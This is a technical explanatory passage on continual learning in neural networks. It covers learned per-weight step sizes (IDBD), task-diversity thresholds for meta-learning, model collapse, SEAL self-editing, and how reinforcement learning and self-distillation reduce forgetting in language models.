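Let δ be the target minus the prediction, and x_i the input to weight w_i. Each weight also has a step size α_i, its logarithm β_i, and a trace h_i of its recent changes. For every example, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give the updates as

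β_i ← β_i + θδx_ih_i
α_i ← exp(β_i)
w_i ← w_i + α_iδx_i
h_i ← h_i × max(0, 1 − α_ix_i²) + α_iδx_i

The constant θ sets how fast the step sizes change. The product δx_i gives the direction in which the current example pushes the weight. If this agrees with the recent weight changes recorded in h_i, the earlier steps were too small, so the step size goes up. If it disagrees, the earlier steps overshot or followed noise, so the step size goes down. Updating the logarithm of each step size keeps the step size positive and allows it to change by large factors.

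As an example, suppose a model has two weights that start at zero, and the target is always 1. The first input is also always 1, so the first weight is useful. The second input alternates between 1 and −1 and carries no information about the target. Both step sizes start at 0.1, and θ is 1.

| Example | Inputs | Error | Step size of useful weight | Step size of noisy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
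| 1st | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| 3rd | (1, 1) | 0.78 | 0.129 | 0.091 |
| 4th | (1, −1) | 0.77 | 0.159 | 0.086 |

On the first example, both weights rise to 0.1. The second example raises the useful weight again but lowers the noisy one, so their step sizes diverge. After four examples, the useful weight is learning almost twice as fast as the noisy one.

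Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a harder problem with two weights. One weight's best value was always 0, while the other's had an even chance of flipping between −1 and 1 every 20 steps. The best step sizes were 0 for the constant weight and about 0.33 for the changing one, and IDBD consistently moved towards them. RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, mostly raised or lowered both step sizes together and sometimes ended up further from the best values than it started. RMSProp adjusts step sizes according to the size of the gradients, which was about the same for both weights.

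IDBD can also set how fast old evidence fades in the one-number estimator when the rate of drift is unknown. Degris and colleagues changed the rate of drift every 50,000 steps with no signal to the learner, and IDBD tracked the best step size closely. RMSProp moved its step size in the wrong direction, because faster drift caused larger errors and RMSProp responded to larger errors with smaller steps.

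*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) compares IDBD with plain gradient descent on a task with 20 weights, of which 15 should stay at zero and five should occasionally flip sign. The average squared error was 1.49 for IDBD and 3.63 for gradient descent. The paper also introduces FADE, which learns how quickly each weight should decay towards zero. Combining FADE with IDBD reduced the error to 1.25. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) extends learned step sizes to linear agents that choose actions, where they also improved performance.

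### What learned step sizes can protect

A small step size can reduce forgetting. In the two-weight model that first learned task A, training on B with equal step sizes lowers the output on A from 1 to 0.36. If the first weight's step size were a tenth of the second's, the output would fall only to 0.85, because the second weight would change much more than the first.

However, IDBD wouldn't find that ratio if all of A came before B. During A, every error pushes the first weight up, so its step size grows. The second weight's input is zero, so its step size doesn't change. When B starts, the first weight therefore learns faster than the second, though it should learn more slowly. If it learned twice as fast throughout B, the output on A would fall to 0.22, which is worse than with equal step sizes.

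If A and B keep alternating, A pushes the first weight up and B pushes it down. Once these pushes roughly balance, IDBD reduces that weight's step size. IDBD relies on this balance to identify which weights to protect, so it needs a stream in which old tasks return. If the network learns a skill once and doesn't practise it again, the balance doesn't develop and IDBD has no signal to protect that skill's weights.

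A weight that has slowed down may be slow to speed up again, because the trace h_i contains only changes the weight has already made, and these are small when the step size is small. With a constant error, the time a step size takes to double is roughly inversely proportional to its square root, so a step size 100 times smaller takes about ten times as long to double. Weights that slowed down during 20 years of stable tax law may therefore adapt slowly when the law changes.

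IDBD also has practical problems. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. They described extending IDBD to deep networks as an open problem, since it was derived for a linear model whose inputs don't change. In a deep network, a weight near the output may stop being useful when the layers below it change, even if its own step size is tiny.

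Ramesh and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by applying FADE only to a network's last layer. They ran the same kind of reshuffled-label test as Elsayed and Mahmood, also with characters, but for 2,000 shuffles instead of 400. The network averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best earlier method they tested. But ordinary gradient descent with one well-chosen decay rate for the whole last layer reached 80%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the last layer forget while the others didn't. Learning the decay rates mainly made the network less sensitive to a bad initial choice. Forgetting also helps on this test because each shuffle makes the old labels wrong.

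### Blocks that update at different rates

Google's Nested Learning applies learning at several speeds to language models. Behrouz and Mirrokni describe a model as a set of nested learning problems, ordered by how often each one updates. An ordinary transformer has just two speeds. Its attention layers process the current text, while its feedforward layers hold what it learned in training and don't change in use.

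Their alternative, a continuum memory system, fills the gap with memory blocks that update at different frequencies. As a made-up example, one block might update every 100 tokens and another every 10,000. If each update averages over all the text since the last one, the slower block learns from a wider mixture of topics at once, a little like training on shuffled data. It could still forget a subject that is absent for many of its updates.

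Google built a model called Hope to test the idea. It is based on Titans, an earlier design with a long-term memory that prioritizes surprising information. Titans has two levels of updating, and Hope adds the continuum of memory blocks and a mechanism for modifying its own memory process.

In Google's tests, Hope predicted text better than Titans, Samba and a standard transformer, and answered common-sense questions more accurately. It also did better than several competitors at finding specific information in long texts. Behrouz and Mirrokni say that Nested Learning is meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The results they chart in their announcement support a more modest claim, that memory at several speeds helps a model use long texts. They don't show whether Hope still has an old skill after learning others for a long time. The announcement mentions experiments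 on continual learning, but those results are in the full paper.

### From features to plans

Rich Sutton's OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture is a more ambitious stack of learning loops. It is a design for a whole agent that would build increasingly abstract concepts from its own experience. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every part learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent learns by testing how well its updates work on later data.

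The agent repeats five steps, which a household robot can illustrate:

1. **Feature:** the robot combines existing features into a new one, such as "the kettle is full".
2. **Subtask:** it sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. **Option:** it learns a way of acting that solves the problem, together with a rule for when to stop.
4. **Model:** it learns to predict the result of using the option, for instance where it will be standing and how much reward it will have collected.
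5. **Planning:** it uses the prediction to plan in large steps, such as filling the kettle and then making tea, without considering every movement of its arm.

The agent can then use the new options and models to build further features. It also tracks how useful everything is, so that it can discard what doesn't help. All of this runs at the same time, without a separate training phase.

The design depends on continual learning that works. If the feature for a full kettle drifts, the robot's option may stop at the wrong moment, its model will predict the wrong result, and its plans for making tea will fail. The DQN with separate output layers had a simpler version of this problem.

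Sutton acknowledges this dependence. According to the blogger galtay's summary of his 2025 talk on OaK, Sutton labelled each step by how much progress researchers had made, and one label was "Would be done if we could do continual deep learning and meta-learning". In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that continual deep learning was perhaps the most important early step in his research plan because it "unlocks everything else". Since OaK's design relies on a solution to the problem, it isn't evidence that one exists.

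### The claim that forgetting is curable

In the same 2026 interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The first part of his proposed cure is to learn a separate step size for every weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that ought to change. The second part is to keep generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does. He said that he and Javed hoped to combine the two well "in the next couple years".

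This is a reasonable research programme, but the published evidence is much too weak to justify the word "totally". IDBD has succeeded most clearly in linear models, on problems that test whether a learner can ignore irrelevant inputs and follow a changing target. There is good evidence that continual backpropagation restores plasticity, but it can delete the units that a rarely used skill depends on. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports on the first research post from Oak Lab, the company that Sutton and Javed founded to pursue these ideas. The post presents a version of IDBD for neural networks that reportedly finds a real pattern in noisy data where ordinary gradient descent fails. Coping with noise is useful for a continual learner, but this result doesn't test whether the learner retains old skills.

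Sutton's own big world hypothesis also implies that some forgetting is unavoidable, so good step sizes and new units could at most prevent the rest.

Sutton also says that a mind that is always changing has to stay consistent instead of "drifting off into crazy land", and he calls achieving this his and Javed's biggest ambition. Neither part of the cure clearly solves this problem. Small step sizes would slow the drift but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

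Javed doesn't think engineers could add these algorithms to an existing language model and start updating it. He would train a new model from scratch, because the algorithms have to learn how to learn while the network acquires its knowledge. The two-weight model suggests why. Its weights after task A don't indicate which changes would do harm, so if the step sizes started adapting at that point, they would adjust only after updates had done some of the damage.

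## When a stack of learning loops would stop generalising

Javed's plan requires a network to learn how to learn while it is still acquiring knowledge. Learning how to learn takes many tasks, and the network may lose its ability to learn before it has trained on enough of them.

In a stack of two loops, a fast loop learns each task and a slow loop adjusts how the fast one learns. At first, the slow loop's rule may suit only the tasks it has already been trained on. It needs some number of different tasks, G, before its rule also helps with new kinds of task. The fast loop can learn some number of tasks in sequence, P, before it learns the next one worse than a freshly initialised network would. If P is smaller than G, the fast loop falls behind a fresh network before the slow loop has had enough tasks to generalise.

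This inequality is this reference's own, not an established result, and its numbers are illustrative. None of the experiments below measures both G and P in one system.

### A race with made-up numbers

Suppose P is 500 and G is 2,000. When the fast loop starts to decline after 500 tasks, the slow loop has had only a quarter of the 2,000 it needs. Later tasks provide poorer evidence about how to learn, because the fast loop learns them less and less well.

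Suppose each task counts towards G in proportion to how well the fast loop learns it, compared with a fresh network. If that share halves every 500 tasks after the 500th, all the later tasks together add the equivalent of only about 720 well-learned tasks, however long the stream lasts. The total never exceeds about 1,220, so the stack never becomes general.

A slower decline can change the outcome. If the share halves every 1,500 tasks, the stack reaches 2,000 after about 3,060 tasks. The inequality is therefore most reliable when plasticity falls steeply after P.

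Adding layer normalisation and weight decay to the fast loop could repair the failing case. If this raised P to 3,000, the slow loop would reach 2,000 tasks while the fast one still learned as well as a fresh network. Resetting the fast network every 400 tasks would also work, provided that the slow loop's settings survived each reset. But the network would lose its old skills at each reset, so the stack would still fail at continual learning even if the slow loop reached 2,000 tasks.

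### How many tasks it takes to become general

The best evidence on G comes from in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The fast loop runs inside the network as it processes one sequence of examples. The slow loop is gradient descent, which changes the weights over many sequences.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task they multiplied the pixels by a random matrix and reassigned the ten labels. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

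When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them, so it did well from the first image and didn't improve as it received more. With more training tasks, it used the examples to work out which of those tasks it had been given, so it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. Only a large enough model trained on at least 8,192 tasks also improved on tasks it had never trained on.

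The procedure the transformer had learned also worked on some other kinds of image. After training only on digits, the transformer received 99 labelled pictures of clothing and labelled the hundredth correctly 62% of the time. Ordinary gradient descent, given the same number of examples one at a time, reached 51%. The transformer generalised less well to colour photographs from CIFAR-10, where it scored 19% and guessing would score 10%.

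Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, located the threshold more precisely in a simpler problem. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights, and the transformer had to predict outputs from up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers compared it with two ideal estimators. One is given the training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The other, ridge regression, allows for any weights.

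A version with one weight shows how differently these behave on a new task. Suppose training contained only two tasks, with weights of 1 and −1, and the new task's weight is 0.2. Every example has an input of 1 and an output of exactly 0.2. With the paper's noise variance of 0.25, the two estimators predict:

| | After 1 example | After 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the known tasks | 0.66 | 1.00 |
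| Ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.19 |

More examples make the first estimator worse because they increase the probability it assigns to the task being the nearer of its two known tasks.

When trained on few tasks, the transformer behaved like an estimator that assumes every task is one of those, but when trained on many, it behaved like ridge regression. More training on the same tasks made it worse at new ones if the number of training tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and better if the number was above it. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

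G therefore depends on the learner as well as the tasks. Doubling the number of weights per task roughly doubled the threshold. Making the small transformer deeper or wider also raised it, while stronger weight decay lowered it but reduced accuracy somewhat. Dohare and colleagues found that wider networks lose less plasticity, so enlarging a network may raise both P and G. Weight decay looks more promising, since it can also slow the loss of plasticity. But these effects come from different systems and may not combine. A network can also be too small, as the small models that Kirsch and colleagues trained didn't become general at all.

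Varied tasks also take longer to learn from. In one of Kirsch and colleagues' runs, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some runs with very many tasks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau. It disappeared when part of every batch used one fixed assignment of labels, perhaps because the network could first memorise something easy. In a stack whose network wears out, time spent on a plateau would use up some of P.

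These thresholds are hard to compare directly with the experiments on loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues' deep network had lost nearly all its advantage over a linear one after 2,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, well short of 8,192 tasks, but it trained much longer on each pair and saw the pairs one after another. The transformers' tasks were short, came in random order and could recur. The transformers' fast loop also starts afresh with every sequence, so it can't lose plasticity from one task to the next, although the weights that produce it can change.

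### A learned loop can disappear

Those weights can change enough to remove the fast loop. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled images. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the transformers could copy the label from them. But every character kept its label throughout training, so the transformers could also memorise the labels in their weights. To distinguish these strategies, the researchers randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 in test sequences, which made memorised labels useless.

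In-context learning appeared, then gradually gave way to memorised labels, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak, and missed the decline. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as training ran. The researchers didn't test large language models, whose training data are far more varied.

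Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the network memorised each character's label but gave that label only if it appeared somewhere in the input. Both strategies relied on the same parts of the second layer, and the switch happened mostly in the first. The researchers argue that in-context learning appears first because it develops faster than the hybrid strategy and lies close to the path towards it.

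They capture this in a small model, which has roughly the form

loss = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + αC

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the memorised strategy, and C measures the competition between them. If E₁ reaches zero first, μE₂ remains, so training keeps improving the memorised strategy. As that strategy develops, the competition term displaces in-context learning. If μ is zero, in-context learning stays because it develops faster and has no lasting disadvantage.

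So, as a remedy, they made the matching image in the input identical to the one the network had to label, which made in-context learning more accurate. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

The order of training mattered too. The researchers trained a network on sequences that only the memorised strategy could solve, then trained saved versions of it on data that either strategy could solve. Early versions still developed in-context learning for a while, but later ones never did. A stack that starts with hundreds of narrow tasks might therefore never generalise, even if more than G varied tasks arrive afterwards.

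A stack that crosses G can therefore cross back. In these experiments, the slow loop removed an ability to learn because the training tasks could be solved without that ability. A stack needs a continuing supply of tasks it can't solve from memory alone.

### The loops need different speeds

A slow loop gets misleading feedback if it changes a setting before the fast loop has had time to respond. Suppose the slow loop must choose between two step sizes for the fast loop. With the larger one, the fast loop's score rises from 0 towards 0.7 and covers 63% of that distance in 10 steps. With the smaller one, the score rises from 0 towards 0.9 but takes 100 steps to cover the same share. After 20 steps the scores are 0.61 and 0.16, so the slow loop picks the larger step size, even though the smaller one scores higher after about 150 steps.

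The theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation describes when a pair of loops like this will settle. Both step sizes shrink towards zero, but the slow loop's shrinks faster. For example, if the fast loop's step size at step n is 1/n^0.6 and the slow loop's is 1/n, the fast loop's is about 250 times the slow loop's by the millionth step. The slow loop's settings change so little that the fast loop has almost finished responding to them by the time the slow loop gets its feedback. Both loops converge under suitable conditions, for instance if the fast loop has a single stable resting point for every setting of the slow one.

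However, 1/n is also the hardening schedule of the estimator that assumes a constant world. In a changing world the step sizes have to stay above zero, so the loops can follow a moving target, but they keep fluctuating around it and don't converge. With a fixed step size a and noise of variance 1, the variance of the estimator's error around a constant value settles at

a/(2 − a)

Cutting a from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces this variance about tenfold, but makes the loop slower to follow real change.

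Designs such as Hope have loops that learn at different speeds, but this makes it harder for the slow loop to improve the fast loop before the fast loop declines. If the slow loop changes only once every 25 tasks, and the fast loop declines after 500, there is time for only 20 changes. A shorter interval allows more changes, but each is based on worse evidence because it draws on fewer tasks.

### Scoring an update by its later effects

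Even a slow loop can learn the wrong rule if its score covers only the current task. After learning task A, the two-weight model can solve task B by moving to (0.36, −0.48) or to (1, −1.33). If the score is the error on B straight after the update, both moves score perfectly. Only the second still solves A, so a later test on A would distinguish them.

The same applies to plasticity. A large update might solve the current task quickly but also kill units that the next hundred tasks would have used. A score taken immediately measures the speed but not the damage. Over many tasks, a slow loop using that score may come to favour updates that bring P closer.

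Delayed scores are harder to use. When an engineer retests a task 100 tasks later, 99 other updates have also affected the result, so the slow loop needs many more examples to learn which kinds of update cause lasting harm, which raises G. A practical system would probably combine an immediate score with retests after several delays.

### When the system makes its own data

G is a count of different tasks, so a stack that generates its own training data can process thousands of tasks without getting much closer to it. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which can happen when each generation of a model trains on the output of the previous one. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the data lose most of their variety.

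Finite samples are enough to cause this. Suppose one kind of case makes up 1% of the data, and a model that has learned this perfectly generates 100 examples. There is a 37% chance that none of them will be of that kind. If that happens and the next model trains only on those examples, it can't learn that the rare case exists, and neither can any model after it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original real data and adding each generation's output to it. If the output replaces the old data instead, errors build up. For example, in a model with one unknown number, each generation might estimate a mean from 100 measurements with variance 1, then generate 100 new measurements around its estimate. With replacement, the variance of the error grows by 1/100 each generation and reaches 1 after 100 generations.

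If all the data stay in the pool, the kth batch is only 1/k of it and adds 1/(100k²) to the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the variance stays below 0.0165 no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression and saw a similar contrast in experiments with language models.

Like replaying everything, this cure makes new data count for less and less and requires storage to grow without limit. A system with fixed storage could instead reserve one part of it for old real data and another for recent real data.

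Real data can also become narrow, as with the robot that avoids stairs. To prevent this, the robot must keep exploring, or someone else must choose some of its tasks.

### SEAL, a stack of two loops

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT built a stack of this kind in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025). Their system, SEAL, trains a language model to write its own training data. In the main experiment, the model receives a short passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it, called a self-edit. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, changing a small set of added weights. The model then answers questions about the passage without the passage in its input, and its accuracy is the self-edit's score.

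The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to improve the self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers fine-tune a copy on each self-edit three times, with different random seeds, and keep the self-edit with the best average score for each passage. They then train the model to write more like the 50 winners. After two rounds, they tested it on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 in a single training run:

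| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop had trained on only 100 passages, but what it learned carried over to new passages and to a training run with many passages at once. In a second experiment, the outer loop trained on 11 grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark. On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before that training. The researchers had chosen puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right settings.

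These numbers are far below 8,192, probably because the outer loop had much less to learn. For the puzzles, it only chose from a short list of data transformations and training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could be any program that updates the system, whereas SEAL writes only data and settings for a fixed update method. An outer loop with more freedom would probably need many more tasks. Most of SEAL's gain on the passages came in the first two rounds, so the outer loop may have learned only a good style for short factual texts.

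SEAL's two loops run at very different speeds, with 750 fine-tuning runs in the inner loop for each time the outer loop changes how the model writes its self-edits. But every run within a round starts from the same weights, and the system discards the fine-tuned copy after scoring it. The outer loop therefore never trains on a model that has already been through a long series of edits. The system also scores each self-edit immediately, and only on questions about the current passage, so a self-edit that damages older knowledge is not penalised if the model answers those questions correctly.

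When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another and kept each update, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse, as the two-weight model would suggest. They propose changing the reward to penalise such losses. Their test measures forgetting and doesn't compare the edited model with a fresh one on new passages, so it gives no estimate of P.

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) checks each update before making it permanent. If an update causes too much forgetting on earlier passages, the system searches for a smaller version that stays within a set limit, and rejects the update if it finds none. Hoy and Celik compared three ways of measuring forgetting, in 12 runs of eight edits each. Directly testing answers to old questions gave the best overall results, even though all three checks allowed a similar amount of change in the model's output probabilities.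 The comparison is tentative because it uses the better of two evaluations for each method and because eight edits is a short run.

Such a check blocks harmful updates but doesn't teach the outer loop to write better ones. It can also harden the model, because a strict budget will reject some useful edits, as Hoy and Celik acknowledge. A loose budget that resets with every edit can instead allow too much forgetting, since eight edits that each lose 7 percentage points would lose 56 in all.

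SEAL has some protection against model collapse, because the passages, questions and correct answers all come from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write its own questions, which would let the outer loop train on text that comes without them. This would weaken the protection, because a model that misread a passage could write questions whose expected answers repeated the mistake. The outer loop would then reward self-edits that taught the mistake.

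### Warning signs

Each of these failures should show up in measurements that an engineer can take while the system is running:

| What the stack needs | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enough different tasks | Learning curves on unfamiliar kinds of task | Practice helps only on familiar kinds, and longer training makes the others worse |
| A fast loop that can still learn | Train a copy of the network, with any protection switched off, and a fresh network on the same new task | The copy falls further behind at each check |
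| A learned loop that lasts | Familiar inputs with newly shuffled labels | Scores fall while the training loss also falls |
| Separate speeds | Hold each slow-loop setting fixed in a copy for much longer than usual | The ranking of the settings changes after the point at which the slow loop would have chosen |
| Scoring by later effects | Retest each task after 10, 100 and 1,000 more tasks | Immediate scores rise while delayed scores fall |
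| Varied data | Compare the system's data with a fixed sample of real cases, including rare ones | Rare cases become scarcer, or errors on them rise |

Training loss is a poor substitute for these tests. It kept falling while Singh and colleagues' transformers lost in-context learning. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the transformers that could solve new tasks had a higher training loss than the best memorising solution, so choosing the model with the lowest loss could have meant choosing one that memorised.

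A single bad reading can also mislead. During the plateau that Kirsch and colleagues observed, the loss on unseen tasks rose shortly before the transformer began to generalise. A stack about to generalise could therefore look much like one that is overfitting. The engineer could train a copy for longer and see whether its error on unfamiliar tasks drops, but this isn't possible for a stack that gets only one run.

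The slow loop's score must also exclude the test tasks. If the slow loop adjusts its rule to do well on 50 unfamiliar tasks, those 50 become training tasks, and good results on them no longer show that the rule works on new ones.

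## What large language models show

Most of the experiments so far used small networks that learned from digits, photographs or simple games. Large language models are a much bigger test. Their developers train them in stages on very different data, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

### Why training in stages works

After pretraining on general text, a typical model goes through mid-training on data closer to what it will need later. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that succeed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this sequence wouldn't work if language models suffered badly from forgetting or loss of plasticity. Scale and pretraining must therefore have greatly reduced both problems, even if neither is gone.

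According to the essay, scale has this effect because wider networks have sparser gradients, which are closer to perpendicular from one task to the next. Interference depends on the cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients. For two random directions among n weights, the cosine is typically roughly 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million, so a larger network could have less interference. But real gradients aren't random, and training on two tasks that use the same features changes the same weights however large the network is.

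The essay also cites evidence that pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and that this advantage grows with size. Its author and colleagues have proposed that larger language models learn more because they have less interference, so a rare pattern survives in the weights until the next example of it appears.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of this. Ramasesh and colleagues found that widening small image classifiers about tenfold made little difference to forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) cite several studies in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting, but still call forgetting a persistent obstacle. Their experiments show that it can be severe in models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

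### A few stages or an endless stream

A model's ability to keep learning through four or five training stages is weak evidence that it could do so through an endless stream. If each stage removed 0.5% of a model's remaining ability to learn, it would still have 97.5% after five stages, and probably nobody would notice the loss. After 500 stages it would have 8%. Developers also choose the order of the stages, smooth the transitions between them and can discard a run that goes wrong. A system that learns in use can't rely on any of this. Even in the usual pipeline, longer pretraining made OLMo-1B harder to fine-tune.

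A direct test would update a language model hundreds of times, then compare how well it and the original pretrained model learn something new. A model with random weights would be a poor baseline because it would learn almost nothing from a few thousand examples. The studies described earlier fall well short of this test. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* covered three tasks, and the language model that declined after 12 abrupt changes in Liu and Mou's experiments was small. The success of staged training is therefore good evidence that language models don't collapse rapidly, but weak evidence about whether they harden slowly.

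According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the larger gap between people and language models is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A model could avoid forgetting entirely and still be weak at this. Language models have trained on huge numbers of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. They often learn a task well from examples in their input, but there is no general method for carrying that learning into later conversations.

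### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a language model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using supervised fine-tuning for some copies and reinforcement learning for others. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best results on the new task with scores on six benchmarks of older abilities. Reinforcement learning raised the new scores with hardly any change in the old ones, while the gains from supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

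Reinforcement learning here is "on-policy", meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. It writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A task often has many correct answers, and this procedure favours the ones the model was already inclined to give. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers are in the data, even if it would rarely have written them.

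The researchers measure how far a model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and q is the new model's probability, one version of the distance is

D = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. Each of the trained models below always answers correctly, but they are at very different distances from the original:

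| Model | A | B | C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Drops C and rescales the rest | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always answers B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct model the network can represent, which is the second row here. Supervised fine-tuning on a data set whose example answers all happen to be B leads to the last row.

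To test whether distance predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small network on images of clothing and on a digit task in which any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. Distance on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. Both figures use the KL divergence with p and q swapped; the version above explained 93% on the digit task. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC.

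They also intervened directly by choosing labels that gave the closest fully correct solution, and supervised fine-tuning then forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the solution that training reaches, and reinforcement learning is only one way to reach it. In a separate comparison on chemistry questions, on-policy training worked about as well without penalising wrong answers, so learning from mistakes wasn't the cause either.

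This is some of the best evidence on forgetting in language models, because the measure needs no data from old tasks and the researchers tested it by changing the outcome. But they can't yet explain why moving further on a new task damages old ones. They also didn't test the largest models, and each model learned only one new task. Small movements could add up over hundreds of tasks, and a model sometimes has to move a long way because the right answer has changed.

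Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed occasionally. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average to get its first reward. It may never guess the details of an event that happened after its training ended.

### A model that teaches itself

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combine on-policy training with example answers. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses the same model as both teacher and student:

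1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question together with an expert's answer, and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's text.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes more slowly. The method relies on the model's ability to learn from its input. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them when given a worked example. The model with the example was also closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning was (1.26).

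When one model learned tool use, chemistry and medical questions in sequence, self-distillation improved each skill while keeping the others. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next. The researchers also tested learning new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, required the model to use the facts in ways the articles didn't spell out.

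| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the input | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation nearly matched a model that was given the article. The last row favors that model, because the test always supplied the correct article, while a real system has to find it.

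The method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, whose ability to learn from examples was too weak. It did better by four percentage points with a 7-billion-weight model and by seven with a 14-billion-weight model. Some forgetting remained. The student also picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

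*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a coding benchmark. On-policy self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than ordinary reinforcement learning did, while supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers learned less and forgot more. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that self-distillation can preserve old ways of reaching a solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning overwrites those that conflict with the new data.

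Three skills are still a very short stream. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method favors maximum plasticity by treating the teacher's answer as the complete target, with no separate limit on how far the student moves. Since the teacher's weights follow the student's, a skill that fades in the student will eventually fade in the teacher too, and nothing will then restore it.

### Changing fewer weights

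Another approach is to restrict which weights can change. Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

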